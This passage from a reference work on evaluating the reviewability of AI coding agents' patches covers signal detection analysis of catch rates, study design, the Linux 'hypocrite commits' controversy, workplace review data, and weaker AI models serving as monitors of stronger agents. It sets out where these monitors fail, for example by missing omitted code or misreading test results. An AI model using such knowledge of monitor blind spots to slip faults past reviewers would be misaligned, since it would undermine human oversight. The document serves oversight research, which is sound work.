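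Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements, separates the two explanations. It assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion, and that faulty outputs arouse more on average. The amounts for clean and faulty outputs form two bell curves of equal width. A reviewer rejects whatever lies above their personal threshold, and a stricter reviewer has a lower threshold. The discrimination index, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

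*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(over-rejection rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. For the two agents:

- A: *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.20) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68
- B: *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

A value of zero means that reviewers can't tell faulty outputs from clean ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves *d′* unchanged, which makes it possible to estimate the catch rates if reviewers were equally strict with both agents. If they had rejected 60% of A's clean outputs, as they did with B's, they would have caught about 97% of A's faults. If they had rejected only 20% of B's, as they did with A's, they would have caught about 57% of B's faults. B's higher catch rate therefore reflects stricter reviewing.

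If the same people reviewed both agents, something about B's outputs must have made them stricter. Untidy code could do this by making good and bad patches look equally suspicious.

The formula can't be used if reviewers catch every fault or never reject a clean output, because *z* is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. For example, 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31, which gives a *z* of about 2.1.

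The bell curves are an assumption, and a different one changes the result. Suppose reviewers either find the fault or don't, and when they don't, they reject the output as often as they would a clean one. If *t* is the share of faults they really find and *f* is the over-rejection rate, then:

catch rate = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Solving for *t* gives 75% for both agents. On this account, B's faults are exactly as easy to find as A's, but B's outputs attract more false alarms. Both calculations attribute B's higher catch rate to strictness, but only the first implies that A's faults are easier to find. The reviewers' comments can help to show which account is right. If reviewers correctly name the fault in about 75% of each agent's faulty outputs, the second account fits better. If they name far more of A's faults than of B's, A's faults are easier to find.

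### How many outputs a study needs

Thirty faulty outputs per agent are too few to compare catch rates. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from about 0.63 to 0.90 for agent A and from about 0.74 to 0.97 for agent B. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in A's favour to 28 in B's.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many faulty outputs. With 120 faulty outputs and the same catch rate, A's interval would narrow to 0.72–0.86. A study would need about 200 faulty outputs from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 0.80 and 0.90.

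The difference in *d′* of 0.65 in the example is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.7, so A's advantage could be due to chance. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 160 faulty and 160 clean outputs per agent. The only clear result is the difference in over-rejection, where the two agents' intervals (0.10 to 0.37 and 0.42 to 0.75) don't overlap.

Adding new outputs helps more than having several people review each one, because reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If five people review each of 30 faulty outputs, and their verdicts on the same output have a correlation of 0.3, the 150 verdicts give about as much information as 68 independent ones. A study comparing two agents can use a smaller sample if it plants the same fault in both agents' patches, since it can then compare them task by task.

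### Threats to validity

Half the outputs in the example are faulty, which is probably far more than most reviewers see at work. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets in visual search tasks when the targets are rare, and the same could easily happen in code review. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 patches are faulty, and reviewers judge them as they judged agent A's. They will reject 40 faulty patches and 190 good ones, so most of their rejections will be mistaken, and they will probably become more lenient. If their over-rejection rate falls to 5% and *d′* stays at 1.68, their catch rate drops from 80% to about 52%.

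A study can reduce this problem by making faults rarer, but reviewers then need more time to encounter the same number of faults. If one output in ten is faulty, they have to judge 300 outputs to encounter 30 faults. At 15 minutes per output, this takes 75 hours, compared with 15 hours when half the outputs are faulty.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, and they may also learn what to look for. Someone who has found three reversed comparisons will check every comparison in the next patch, so the study should vary the type of fault and not reveal how many outputs are faulty. If reviewers are equally alert for every agent, the study may still compare the agents fairly even though all the catch rates are too high.

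Planted errors may also differ from the ones the agent makes. One check is to ask people to guess which outputs contain planted errors. McAleese and colleagues trained models to do this and found that small models struggled, which suggests that the planted errors were not obvious. But this check can't show whether the agent would make the same errors itself.

Planting errors in correct outputs could make an agent look more reviewable than it is. Agents tend to succeed on easier tasks, where their patches are probably shorter and clearer. Their real mistakes are more likely to be in long, confused patches for difficult tasks. To see whether this matters, researchers can compare the size of the patches they chose with the size of the agent's failed patches, and include real mistakes from the harder tasks.

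### Consent and the Linux patches

One way to avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment is to send faulty patches to a real project without telling anyone. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota did this to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They used anonymous email accounts to submit "hypocrite commits", their name for small patches that appeared to fix minor problems but introduced new bugs.

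The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted their paper after reviewers placed it in the top 5% of submissions. The conference's programme committee investigated after public criticism. According to IEEE S&P (2021), the researchers had deceived the developers, had not debriefed them, and had risked putting bugs into critical software. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects, but the researchers had not given the board enough detail about the experiment. The researchers later withdrew the paper.

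One of the study's intentionally faulty patches turned out to be valid, and the developers accepted it. They rejected the three buggy ones, but for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". The study had no record of whether reviewers had noticed the bugs, so it couldn't give a catch rate. The acceptance rate for buggy patches is also uncertain, since zero acceptances out of three is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%.

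The study created a lot of extra work for the developers. A reader commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 who helped recheck the university's earlier patches. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised for the extra work and called the study "ill-conceived".

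The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now allow research on developers only if they have explicitly agreed to take part. Under the guidelines, developers who accept patches from the public have consented to receive good-faith contributions, but not deliberately flawed ones.

The programme committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced results at least as good with much less potential for harm. Volunteers can work on a private copy of a real project, where nothing they approve can reach users. Researchers can tell them that some patches contain planted errors, without saying which or how many, and show them the errors afterwards. An ethics board should review the plan before the study begins.

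A company could go further by planting occasional errors in the patches its staff review as part of their normal work, over several months and with their advance agreement. An automatic block would have to stop the patches with planted errors from merging. Faults could then be nearly as rare as they are in practice, and reviewers would have less reason to treat any particular patch as a test.

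## Measuring reviewers' time and effort

A catch rate is hard to judge without knowing how long the reviewers took. If the same people catch 75% of one agent's faults in three minutes per patch but need forty minutes per patch to catch 75% of another's, the first agent's work is much easier to review. Most of the apparent measures of this effort that companies already record depend at least as much on how busy people are and on whether anyone reads the code at all.

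### Six measures of effort

Suppose an agent opens a pull request at 9:00 on Monday. A reviewer gets to it at 15:00, reads for 12 minutes and asks what happens to cancelled orders. The agent changes the code a few minutes later. The reviewer returns at 10:00 on Tuesday, reads for 6 minutes and approves. The pull request took 25 hours from submission to approval, but the reviewer worked on it for 18 minutes, or about 1% of that time.

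| Measure | In the example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active review minutes** | 18 minutes | How much working time the review took | A short review may be easy or careless |
| **Waiting time** | Nearly 25 hours | How long the change was held up | Depends mostly on the reviewer's other work |
| **Rounds of revision** | 1 | How often the author had to change the work | A reviewer who misses a fault asks for no revision |
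| **Comment count** | 1 | How much discussion there was | Reading without commenting counts as nothing |
| **Self-rated effort** | 4 out of 10 | How demanding the review felt | People use the scale differently |
| **Comprehension questions** | 2 of 3 correct | Whether the reviewer understood the change | Someone can understand a change and still not see that it is wrong |

Software can measure a reviewer's active time by logging when the pull request is on screen and pausing the timer after, say, two minutes without scrolling or typing. A reviewer thinking about a difficult line may go longer than that without doing either, so researchers should check whether their results change with a longer cut-off.

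Comprehension questions work best when they ask for a prediction, such as what the export will contain if a customer cancels an order. The researchers can run the program to get the right answer. They should ask only after the reviewer has given a verdict, since the question could lead the reviewer to the fault. If a reviewer approves the faulty patch but predicts its behaviour correctly, they understood the code and probably lost track of the request. If they predict wrongly, the code or its explanation misled them.

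### Running a timed study

When reviewers choose how long to spend, they usually spend longest on the outputs they find hardest. Longer reviews can then have lower catch rates even though extra time helps. To avoid this, researchers can assign time limits at random and plot the catch rate against the minutes allowed. Here are invented results for faulty patches from two agents and from people, with an over-rejection rate of 15% throughout:

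| Time limit | Agent A | Agent B | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 minutes** | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| **5 minutes** | 65% | 35% | 60% |
| **10 minutes** | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| **20 minutes** | 78% | 76% | 80% |

Reviewers reach a catch rate of 60% after about four minutes with agent A's patches and ten with agent B's, which matters a great deal to someone with thirty patches to review. A study that used only the 20-minute limit would find almost no difference between the agents. The 45-second limit in OpenAI's experiment gives a single point on such a curve. Agent A's curve has nearly levelled off by 10 minutes, so reviewers probably need better evidence or more knowledge, not more time, to catch most of the faults they still miss.

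Reviewers should be able to finish early, and those who run out of time should still give a verdict or answer "uncertain". Dropping them would remove the cases that were hardest to review. Average detection times similarly leave out reviewers who never find the fault, which can make a hard fault look easy. If 6 of 20 reviewers find one fault after an average of 3 minutes, and 18 of 20 find another after an average of 5, the first looks easier even though 14 reviewers missed it.

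An 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gap at five minutes requires about 42 faulty outputs per agent. With as many clean outputs, all four limits and all three sources, the design takes 155 hours of review. Using only the 5-minute and 20-minute limits cuts this to 105. Another way to reduce review time is to give everyone 20 minutes and ask for a provisional verdict at 2, 5 and 10. However, someone with 20 minutes may begin by reading the whole patch slowly, while someone with 2 goes straight to the riskiest lines, so the early verdicts only roughly indicate what reviewers would decide under a real limit.

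Reviewers should differ in experience, and above all in how well they know the project. In the workplace data described below, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a study that recruits only people new to the project would describe an unusual situation. It is better to recruit both groups, assign time limits and agents at random within each, and report a separate curve for each group. An averaged curve could hide the fact that only reviewers who know the project can check a particular agent's patches.

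The human-written patches show how hard the tasks are to review, regardless of who does them. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether a catch rate of 35% in five minutes was due to the agent or the task. Researchers can plant an error in the reference patch, but that patch has usually been through review already, while the agent's patch is a first attempt. The version that the human author first submitted is a fairer comparison, if the project's history includes it and it works. Researchers should also hide who wrote each patch, because reviewers often read more or less closely depending on the author's reputation.

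### Review time at 655 firms

No company has published a study like this of its own reviewers, but there is good evidence on how review changes when firms adopt coding agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

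Firms adopted agents at different times, which allows a comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its average review time goes from 10 hours to 16, while the average at a firm that has not yet adopted them goes from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 5 hours. This assumes that review times at both firms would have followed the same trend without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long legal and security approval takes, which has little to do with a firm's growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they began pushing for more output.

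Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these results from the November version:

| Outcome | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | +44% |
| **Pull requests** | +35.7% |
| **Time from submission to approval** | +56.1% |
| **Time waiting for a reviewer** | +59.9% |
| **Active review time** | +58.5% |
| **Comments per change** | +38.6% |
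| **Labour spent on review** | +43.4% |
| **Completed tasks** | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

In the August version, Chen and Stratton also found that reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision. The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* that revision requests nearly doubled.

Other figures suggest that "active review" consists largely of elapsed time, including the hours between comments, so the 58.5% increase probably doesn't measure extra reading time. If there were 35.7% more pull requests and each took 58.5% more work, total review labour would have risen by 115%. Chen and Stratton estimate a rise of 43.4%, which is only about 6% more labour per pull request. The average pull request also grew by about 6%, based on the increases in lines and pull requests. These are rough calculations from separate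 estimates.

Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responded to agents by "reading harder". The extra comments and revisions support this, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. But 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, which may have written some of the extra comments, and bug reports omit faults that nobody has noticed yet. The study gives strong evidence that review became a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that agents' patches are harder to check, since reviewers with a longer queue would take longer to approve even clear patches.

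Review workload can also grow without slowing review as much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the load per reviewer roughly doubled after AI adoption, while the share of changes merged and the share later reverted both held steady. Automated review overtook human review over the same period, so the steady rates don't show that people were handling twice the work.

### Asking the reviewers

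Surveys can reach what the records miss, such as whether people feel able to do the job properly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed a random sample of its reviewers, with 2,590 usable responses. Most of the 24 had especially heavy review loads. The survey asked people who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code became common to compare the two periods:

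| Compared with before AI-assisted authoring | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes that are too large** | 60% | 13% |
| **Difficulty keeping up with reviews** | 56% | 22% |
| **Authors who can't explain a change** | 49% | 26% |
| **Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted** | 47% | 19% |
| **Extra time spent on poorly explained changes** | 42% | 25% |
| **Subtly incorrect code** | 40% | 26% |
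| **Descriptions that lack needed context** | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions have apparently improved, yet more people say they spend extra time working out what a change does. That fits the earlier evidence that a fuller explanation doesn't necessarily make code easier to check. Reviewers also feel rushed, and one interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. Yet 68% said that AI had made their reviewing faster, and only 11% said slower. Both results can be true, because if each review takes 20% less time but there are 50% more of them, total review time still rises by 20%.

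Developers rated three kinds of strategy as most useful:

- The organisation gives people time and support for review, for example by writing down unwritten knowledge about the project so that AI tools can use it.
- Authors do more of the checking before they submit. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring them to revise their work with an AI reviewer first.
- Reviewers concentrate on the concerns that matter most, such as design and whether the change solves the right problem.

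These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured how many minutes the strategies saved or how many faults they caught. The comparisons rely on memory, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. The interviews and survey sometimes disagreed. For instance, interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, but survey respondents said this had become less common.

Other developers report similar strain. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Self-ratings like these help show where reviewers struggle, but they can't replace a catch rate, because a reviewer who misses a well-hidden fault may remember the review as easy.

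### Predicting effort at submission

If researchers could predict review effort when an agent submits a patch, they could estimate this part of reviewability without recruiting reviewers. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried this on 33,707 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Their model used features such as the number of lines and files, file types, description length and which agent wrote the code.

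The model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.957 for identifying the 20% of pull requests with the highest effort. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-effort pull request a higher score than a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A project that flagged the top 20% of pull requests by predicted effort would find 69% of the high-effort ones.

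The result is less impressive than it looks because the other features added little to size, which alone achieved an AUC of 0.933. The model's AUC also fell to 0.83 on projects it had not seen in training, while that of size alone fell to 0.65. Anyone applying such a model to a new benchmark should expect the lower figures.

The bigger problem is that the effort label is based only on comment volume. Dao and colleagues added up all the reviews and comments on each pull request, including messages from bots, though leaving these out changed only about 1% of the labels. By this measure, twenty short messages about a variable name count as far more effort than an hour spent reading a patch and approving it with one remark.

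A pull request that nobody reads scores zero, and many went unread. People merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute of submission, and these were typically smaller than the rest. The model may therefore have learned partly to predict whether anyone would look at a patch. The differences between agents make this more likely, since people merged 42.9% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests within a minute and only 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. Codex's code can't be hundreds of times easier to check, so developers probably use the two tools differently, for example by looking at the code before the pull request opens in one case and afterwards in the other.

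A better test would keep only pull requests that an independent person reviewed, and use the active minutes as the label. The features might still predict effort well, but comment counts aren't enough to tell whether they do.

### Why a fast merge isn't evidence of easy review

Merge times are even easier to misread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people merge agents' pull requests several times faster than human-written ones and discuss them less. These findings don't by themselves show that agents' work is easier to review.

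However, in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their data had received no human review, compared with about 14% of human-written ones. By early 2026, the share for agents had fallen to near the human level.

A simple example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose that people merge every unreviewed pull request after one minute, and that review takes 8 hours for human-written code and 10 hours for agents' code. The shares without review roughly match those that Agarwal and colleagues found:

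| | Merged without review | Time when reviewed | Median merge time | Mean merge time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 14% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 6.9 hours |
| **Agents, mid-2025** | 52% | 10 hours | 1 minute | 4.8 hours |
| **Agents, early 2026** | 14% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 8.6 hours |

In mid-2025, agents' pull requests appeared far quicker to review, although those that people did review took longer. Their median merge time rose from a minute then to 10 hours by early 2026 only because people reviewed them more often. Judging by merge time alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that agents' code had become much harder to check.

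Leaving out unreviewed pull requests helps, but it requires deciding what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the developer didn't write the code but did ask for it and may want it merged.

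The pull requests that remain are not a fair sample either. If a team accepts agents' simple changes without reading them and reads only the worrying ones, the reviewed group will contain the hardest cases, and agents will look worse than they are. Most public records also count a single click on "approve" as a review.

Firms have a strong reason to shorten review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. A firm could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving more changes automatically. Woodruff points out that time to approval falls in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the firm could run the workplace test with planted errors described earlier and check whether the catch rate drops as approval time falls.

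## Using AI reviewers in place of people

Experiments with human reviewers take many hours of skilled work, so evaluators often have AI models review the outputs instead. Shen and colleagues obtained 810 AI reviews of coding agents' patches for about $33, at 0.2 to 12 cents each. At 15 minutes a review, people would have needed about 200 hours.

Models also make some experiments simpler. A study with human reviewers needs new people for every version of a patch or its explanation, but a model doesn't remember earlier versions, so researchers can show it the same patch with ten different explanations. They can also repeat a review to check whether the verdict changes. When Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 patches a second time, it never changed its verdict, though with so few repeats the true rate of changes could be as high as 16%.

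Researchers can also make the reviewer weaker or stronger, but model size is a poor way to do this. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently reviewed code better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, seems more dependable. All three models that Shen and colleagues tested caught more faults at high effort than at low. However, a model on low effort doesn't necessarily miss the same faults as a person in a hurry.

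If a company lets a model approve its patches, that model is the reviewer, so its own catch rate is the right thing to measure. If people will decide whether to approve them, the model is only a stand-in, so the study must first show that outputs that are easier for the model to judge are also easier for people.

### Do models and people find the same code hard?

Some evidence suggests that code that confuses people is also harder for models to predict. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) studied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. According to *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026), perplexity tended to be higher at the points in the code where people's eye movements and brain activity showed surprise or confusion.

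*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) compares which pieces of Java code people understood with which ones AI models understood. The human data came from an earlier study in which 63 students and professional developers answered questions about the code. The models matched people only partly. The match was closest for professional developers and much weaker for students, and telling a model to answer as a student did not reliably improve it. A study of how novices review code therefore can't simply ask a model to act like a novice.

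Some code confuses people but not models. In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) tested short C++ patterns that often mislead programmers. Several patterns, such as expressions that depend on little-known operator precedence rules, did not affect how well three models predicted a program's output. Numbers that start with a zero did cause trouble. C++ reads 013 as 11, and ChatGPT's score fell from five out of five to two when the code contained such numbers. These results are only a first indication because the study used five examples per pattern.

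Models have their own weaknesses. van de Wetering and colleagues cite a study in which superficial changes, such as different variable names or a claim about who wrote the code, lowered models' accuracy in judging code by up to 26.7 percentage points. People may be less sensitive to claims about authorship, which made no clear difference in the experiment by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues.

A direct test would have people and models review the same outputs, with the same evidence, before and after a change that should make them easier to check. Here are some invented results, given as balanced agreement:

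| Reviewer | Original patches | Same patches, shortened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| **Model X** | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| **Model Y** | 61% | 61% | None |

Model X is a better substitute for human reviewers than Model Y. It reviews much better than people do, but shortening the patches affects its score the same way it affects theirs. Model Y scores almost the same as people on the original patches, but anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that shortening patches makes no difference.

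Showing that models and people miss the same faults is not enough to justify using AI reviewers in place of people, because both may find a missing security check harder to spot than a crash and still respond differently to patch length or explanations. Kirchner and colleagues did find that training a model to write solutions that small models could check also made the solutions easier for people to check, but the problems were school maths.

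### Three kinds of evidence

Guo and colleagues, whose isnull patch appeared at the start of this reference, asked when a weaker model can reliably check a stronger agent's work. They collected 411 agent runs and labelled each by running the benchmark's official tests. The 213 runs by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro include both correct and faulty patches. The other 198, by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, contain either a correct patch or no change at all, so they can't show whether reviewers catch faulty patches.

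The researchers added 101 controlled cases, including 37 correct reference patches and 34 patches from which they had deleted one necessary piece, such as a branch of the code that handles a particular input.

Six models acted as reviewers, from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1. All are well behind today's best models. They read the evidence without running any code and answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain" five times, and the majority answer counted. Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence:

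- **The agent's statements** include its summary, its account of the run and any test output that it reports.
- **Organised but unchecked evidence** comes from software that matches the changed code to the requirements and lists possible problems, without testing whether they are real.
- **Checked evidence** comes from a test or other check that the reviewer's side runs independently of the agent.

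Most of the faulty GPT-5.4 runs (76 of 101) left out something the task required. Such faults are hard to see in a patch, which shows only what the agent changed. In the 32 Django runs used to design the experiment, the 8B model saw only the patch and accepted all nine omissions. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faults. Even when also given the full record of the run, one of the mid-sized models caught only 17% of omissions.

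The isnull patch, which wrongly lets the number 1 count as True, shows how the evidence can change the verdict. The 8B model judged it four times:

| Evidence | Majority verdict |
|---|---|
| **Patch only** | Accept |
| **Full record of the run** | Uncertain |
| **Organised but unchecked evidence** | Reject |
| **Official test results** | Reject |

The organised evidence happened to include the right hint, a warning that the agent's way of checking for True or False "can be surprising for 0/1". But the software also attached warnings to good patches. It flagged a correct change to a PHP tool partly because the change edited a test file and contained words such as "array". Given this kind of evidence, the 8B model rejected about three-quarters of the acceptable GPT-5.4 patches.

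GPT-4.1 had the same problem. Its 91% catch rate and 86% over-rejection rate, mentioned earlier, come from the 32 Django runs. In the other 122 GPT-5.4 runs, the figures were 69% and 62%. In the Django runs, it rejected a larger share of both good and faulty patches, but was hardly better at telling them apart.

Correct warnings helped the models notice missing code. In 15 of the controlled cases, the researchers had deleted a branch, but the code still ran. When a warning named the missing piece, the 8B model's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 53% to 100%. The difficulty is producing the right warning without also producing many wrong ones.

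### Official test results as an upper bound

Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the official test results. They tried two formats, with and without the unchecked warnings, and used the 32 Django runs to choose one for each model. They tested the chosen format on the remaining 122 GPT-5.4 runs, of which 90 were faulty:

| Reviewer | Catch rate, organised evidence | Over-rejection, organised evidence | Catch rate, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
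|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the six models improved on both rates. The exception, Qwen 2.5 72B, still became much better at separating good patches from faulty ones, because its catch rate more than doubled while its over-rejection rate barely changed. With organised evidence alone, no model's catch rate was more than 10 percentage points above its over-rejection rate, so the verdicts gave very little information about whether a patch was faulty.

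These results are an upper bound because the official tests also determined the labels, so a reviewer who knows whether those tests passed almost knows the label. In their published prompt, the researchers also tell reviewers to treat the test results as decisive. Nobody has such tests for a new task, so reviewers in practice couldn't expect this much help.

Some models still misread the test results. The 8B model rejected one correct patch in all five votes, and in four of them it claimed that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed. The researchers examined 198 mistaken rejections by Qwen 2.5 72B and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend letting a program act on a decisive test result and sending only unresolved cases to a reviewer.

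No people took part in the study, and the paper gives no reason for this. Its question was about models, and the same design would have taken people 385 hours for each kind of evidence, at five minutes a review. That counts five votes from six reviewers on 154 runs, or 4,620 reviews.

Organised evidence may cause fewer mistaken rejections among people than among AI reviewers, because a programmer would probably ignore a warning about the word "array" and would rarely read "passed" as "failed". It could also mislead people in other ways, for example by drawing their attention away from anything the software didn't list.

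### Replacing the official tests

To see how much of this benefit would survive without the official tests, Guo and colleagues built an automatic procedure:

1. Reject the patch if it changes nothing.
2. Reject it if it introduces an error that software can find without running the program, such as the use of an undefined name.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and discard the test unless it fails on the original code. Then run it on the patched code, and accept the patch if the test passes or reject it if the test fails.
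4. If there is still no verdict, ask the 8B model, which may answer "uncertain".

On 121 of the 122 GPT-5.4 runs, the catch rate was 76% and the over-rejection rate was 66%. On the 59 Gemini runs, the rates were 80% and 67%. The 10-point gap between the two rates on the GPT-5.4 runs is no better than the best reviewer achieved with organised evidence.

The automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to the 8B model, which made 19 of the 21 mistaken rejections. The generated tests were also unreliable. One checked only part of what the task required, and a faulty patch passed it. Another checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for, so even the reference patch failed it.

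Patches that failed a generated test were faulty 82% of the time, but patches that passed were acceptable only 30% of the time. By a rough calculation, that is about the same as the acceptance rate among all patches that changed any code, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. A study shouldn't treat a patch as easy to review just because it comes with one passing test, even if that test fails on the original code.

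### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Benchmarks of AI code review show more broadly how good these stand-ins are. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had nine AI review systems review 174 of these pull requests. The best two, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. More recent models do better on similar material, such as the bugs in CRBugBench.

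Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. The share of comments rated useful is therefore a poor guide to whether a reviewer will notice a serious fault. Every pull request in the benchmark contains a known bug, so it can't be used to measure a reviewer's over-rejection rate.

The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* measures whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as people. It turns 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests into tests. A coding agent revised the code using each AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer got credit for each test that then passed. Code revised from Claude Code's reviews passed 32% of the tests, the highest of the four tools, and code revised from Codex's passed 20%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools' reviews led to a pass.

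The human reviewers score 100% only because the benchmark keeps just the human comments that led the coding agent to a passing revision. The tests can also be too narrow. In one case, both a person and Claude Code objected to a 200-character limit on a database field. The person wanted to remove the limit, while Claude Code suggested raising it, so Claude Code got no credit.

An AI reviewer can be useful even if it doesn't repeat people's comments. Two annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled AI comments to be useful. Compared with people, the AI tools commented more on testing and unusual inputs, and less on design, documentation and maintainability. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made, but about 40% of its additional suggestions pointed to meaningful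 problems. An AI reviewer is thus a poor predictor of what a person will comment on, though its verdicts on correctness might still follow the same pattern as people's.

Shen and colleagues tested those verdicts on particularly difficult material, patches that pass SWE-bench's standard tests but are still wrong. Two of the three authors belong to a project that develops an AI review tool. The models could read the project and run their own tests. The table shows how they did on 55 wrong and 35 correct patches, with unusable answers counted as rejections:

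| Model and effort | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5, low** | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, high** | 55% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5, low** | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5, high** | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5, low** | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5, high** | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

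Even the best setting missed 45% of the wrong patches, but these rates understate how often the models identified faults. In 111 of the 290 mistaken acceptances, the review described the fault but still accepted the patch. The model may have interpreted the bug report as not requiring the missing behaviour, which is a reasonable reading for many of these patches.

Another problem with using models in place of human reviewers is that they may remember the official fixes. Given only the bug reports, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in those fixes that it could not have copied from the reports. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part of it. The bugs whose fixes it fully recalled may have been harder, but testing models on code written after their training is safer.

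AI reviewers can also reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model's catch rate in one study therefore does little to predict how strict it will be with other material, and researchers should measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate again whenever the type of output changes.

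### The argument that human review is obsolete

If models will soon replace human reviewers altogether, it matters less whether they are good stand-ins. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that agents can already meet every goal of review, which he lists as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what has changed.

His claim about style is plausible, since software has enforced many style rules for years. Much of his evidence about defects concerns how well agents write code, such as their SWE-bench scores, but an agent that fixes bugs well may still be a poor judge of someone else's fix. The catch rates above don't refute his claim about defects, because people also miss many of them. Reviewers in the experiment by di Biase and colleagues found fewer than half of the planted faults. People and current models would have to review the same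 agent-written patches to settle the question.

Monperrus expects agents to spread knowledge by writing explanations on demand. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests replacing it with mentoring and pair programming.
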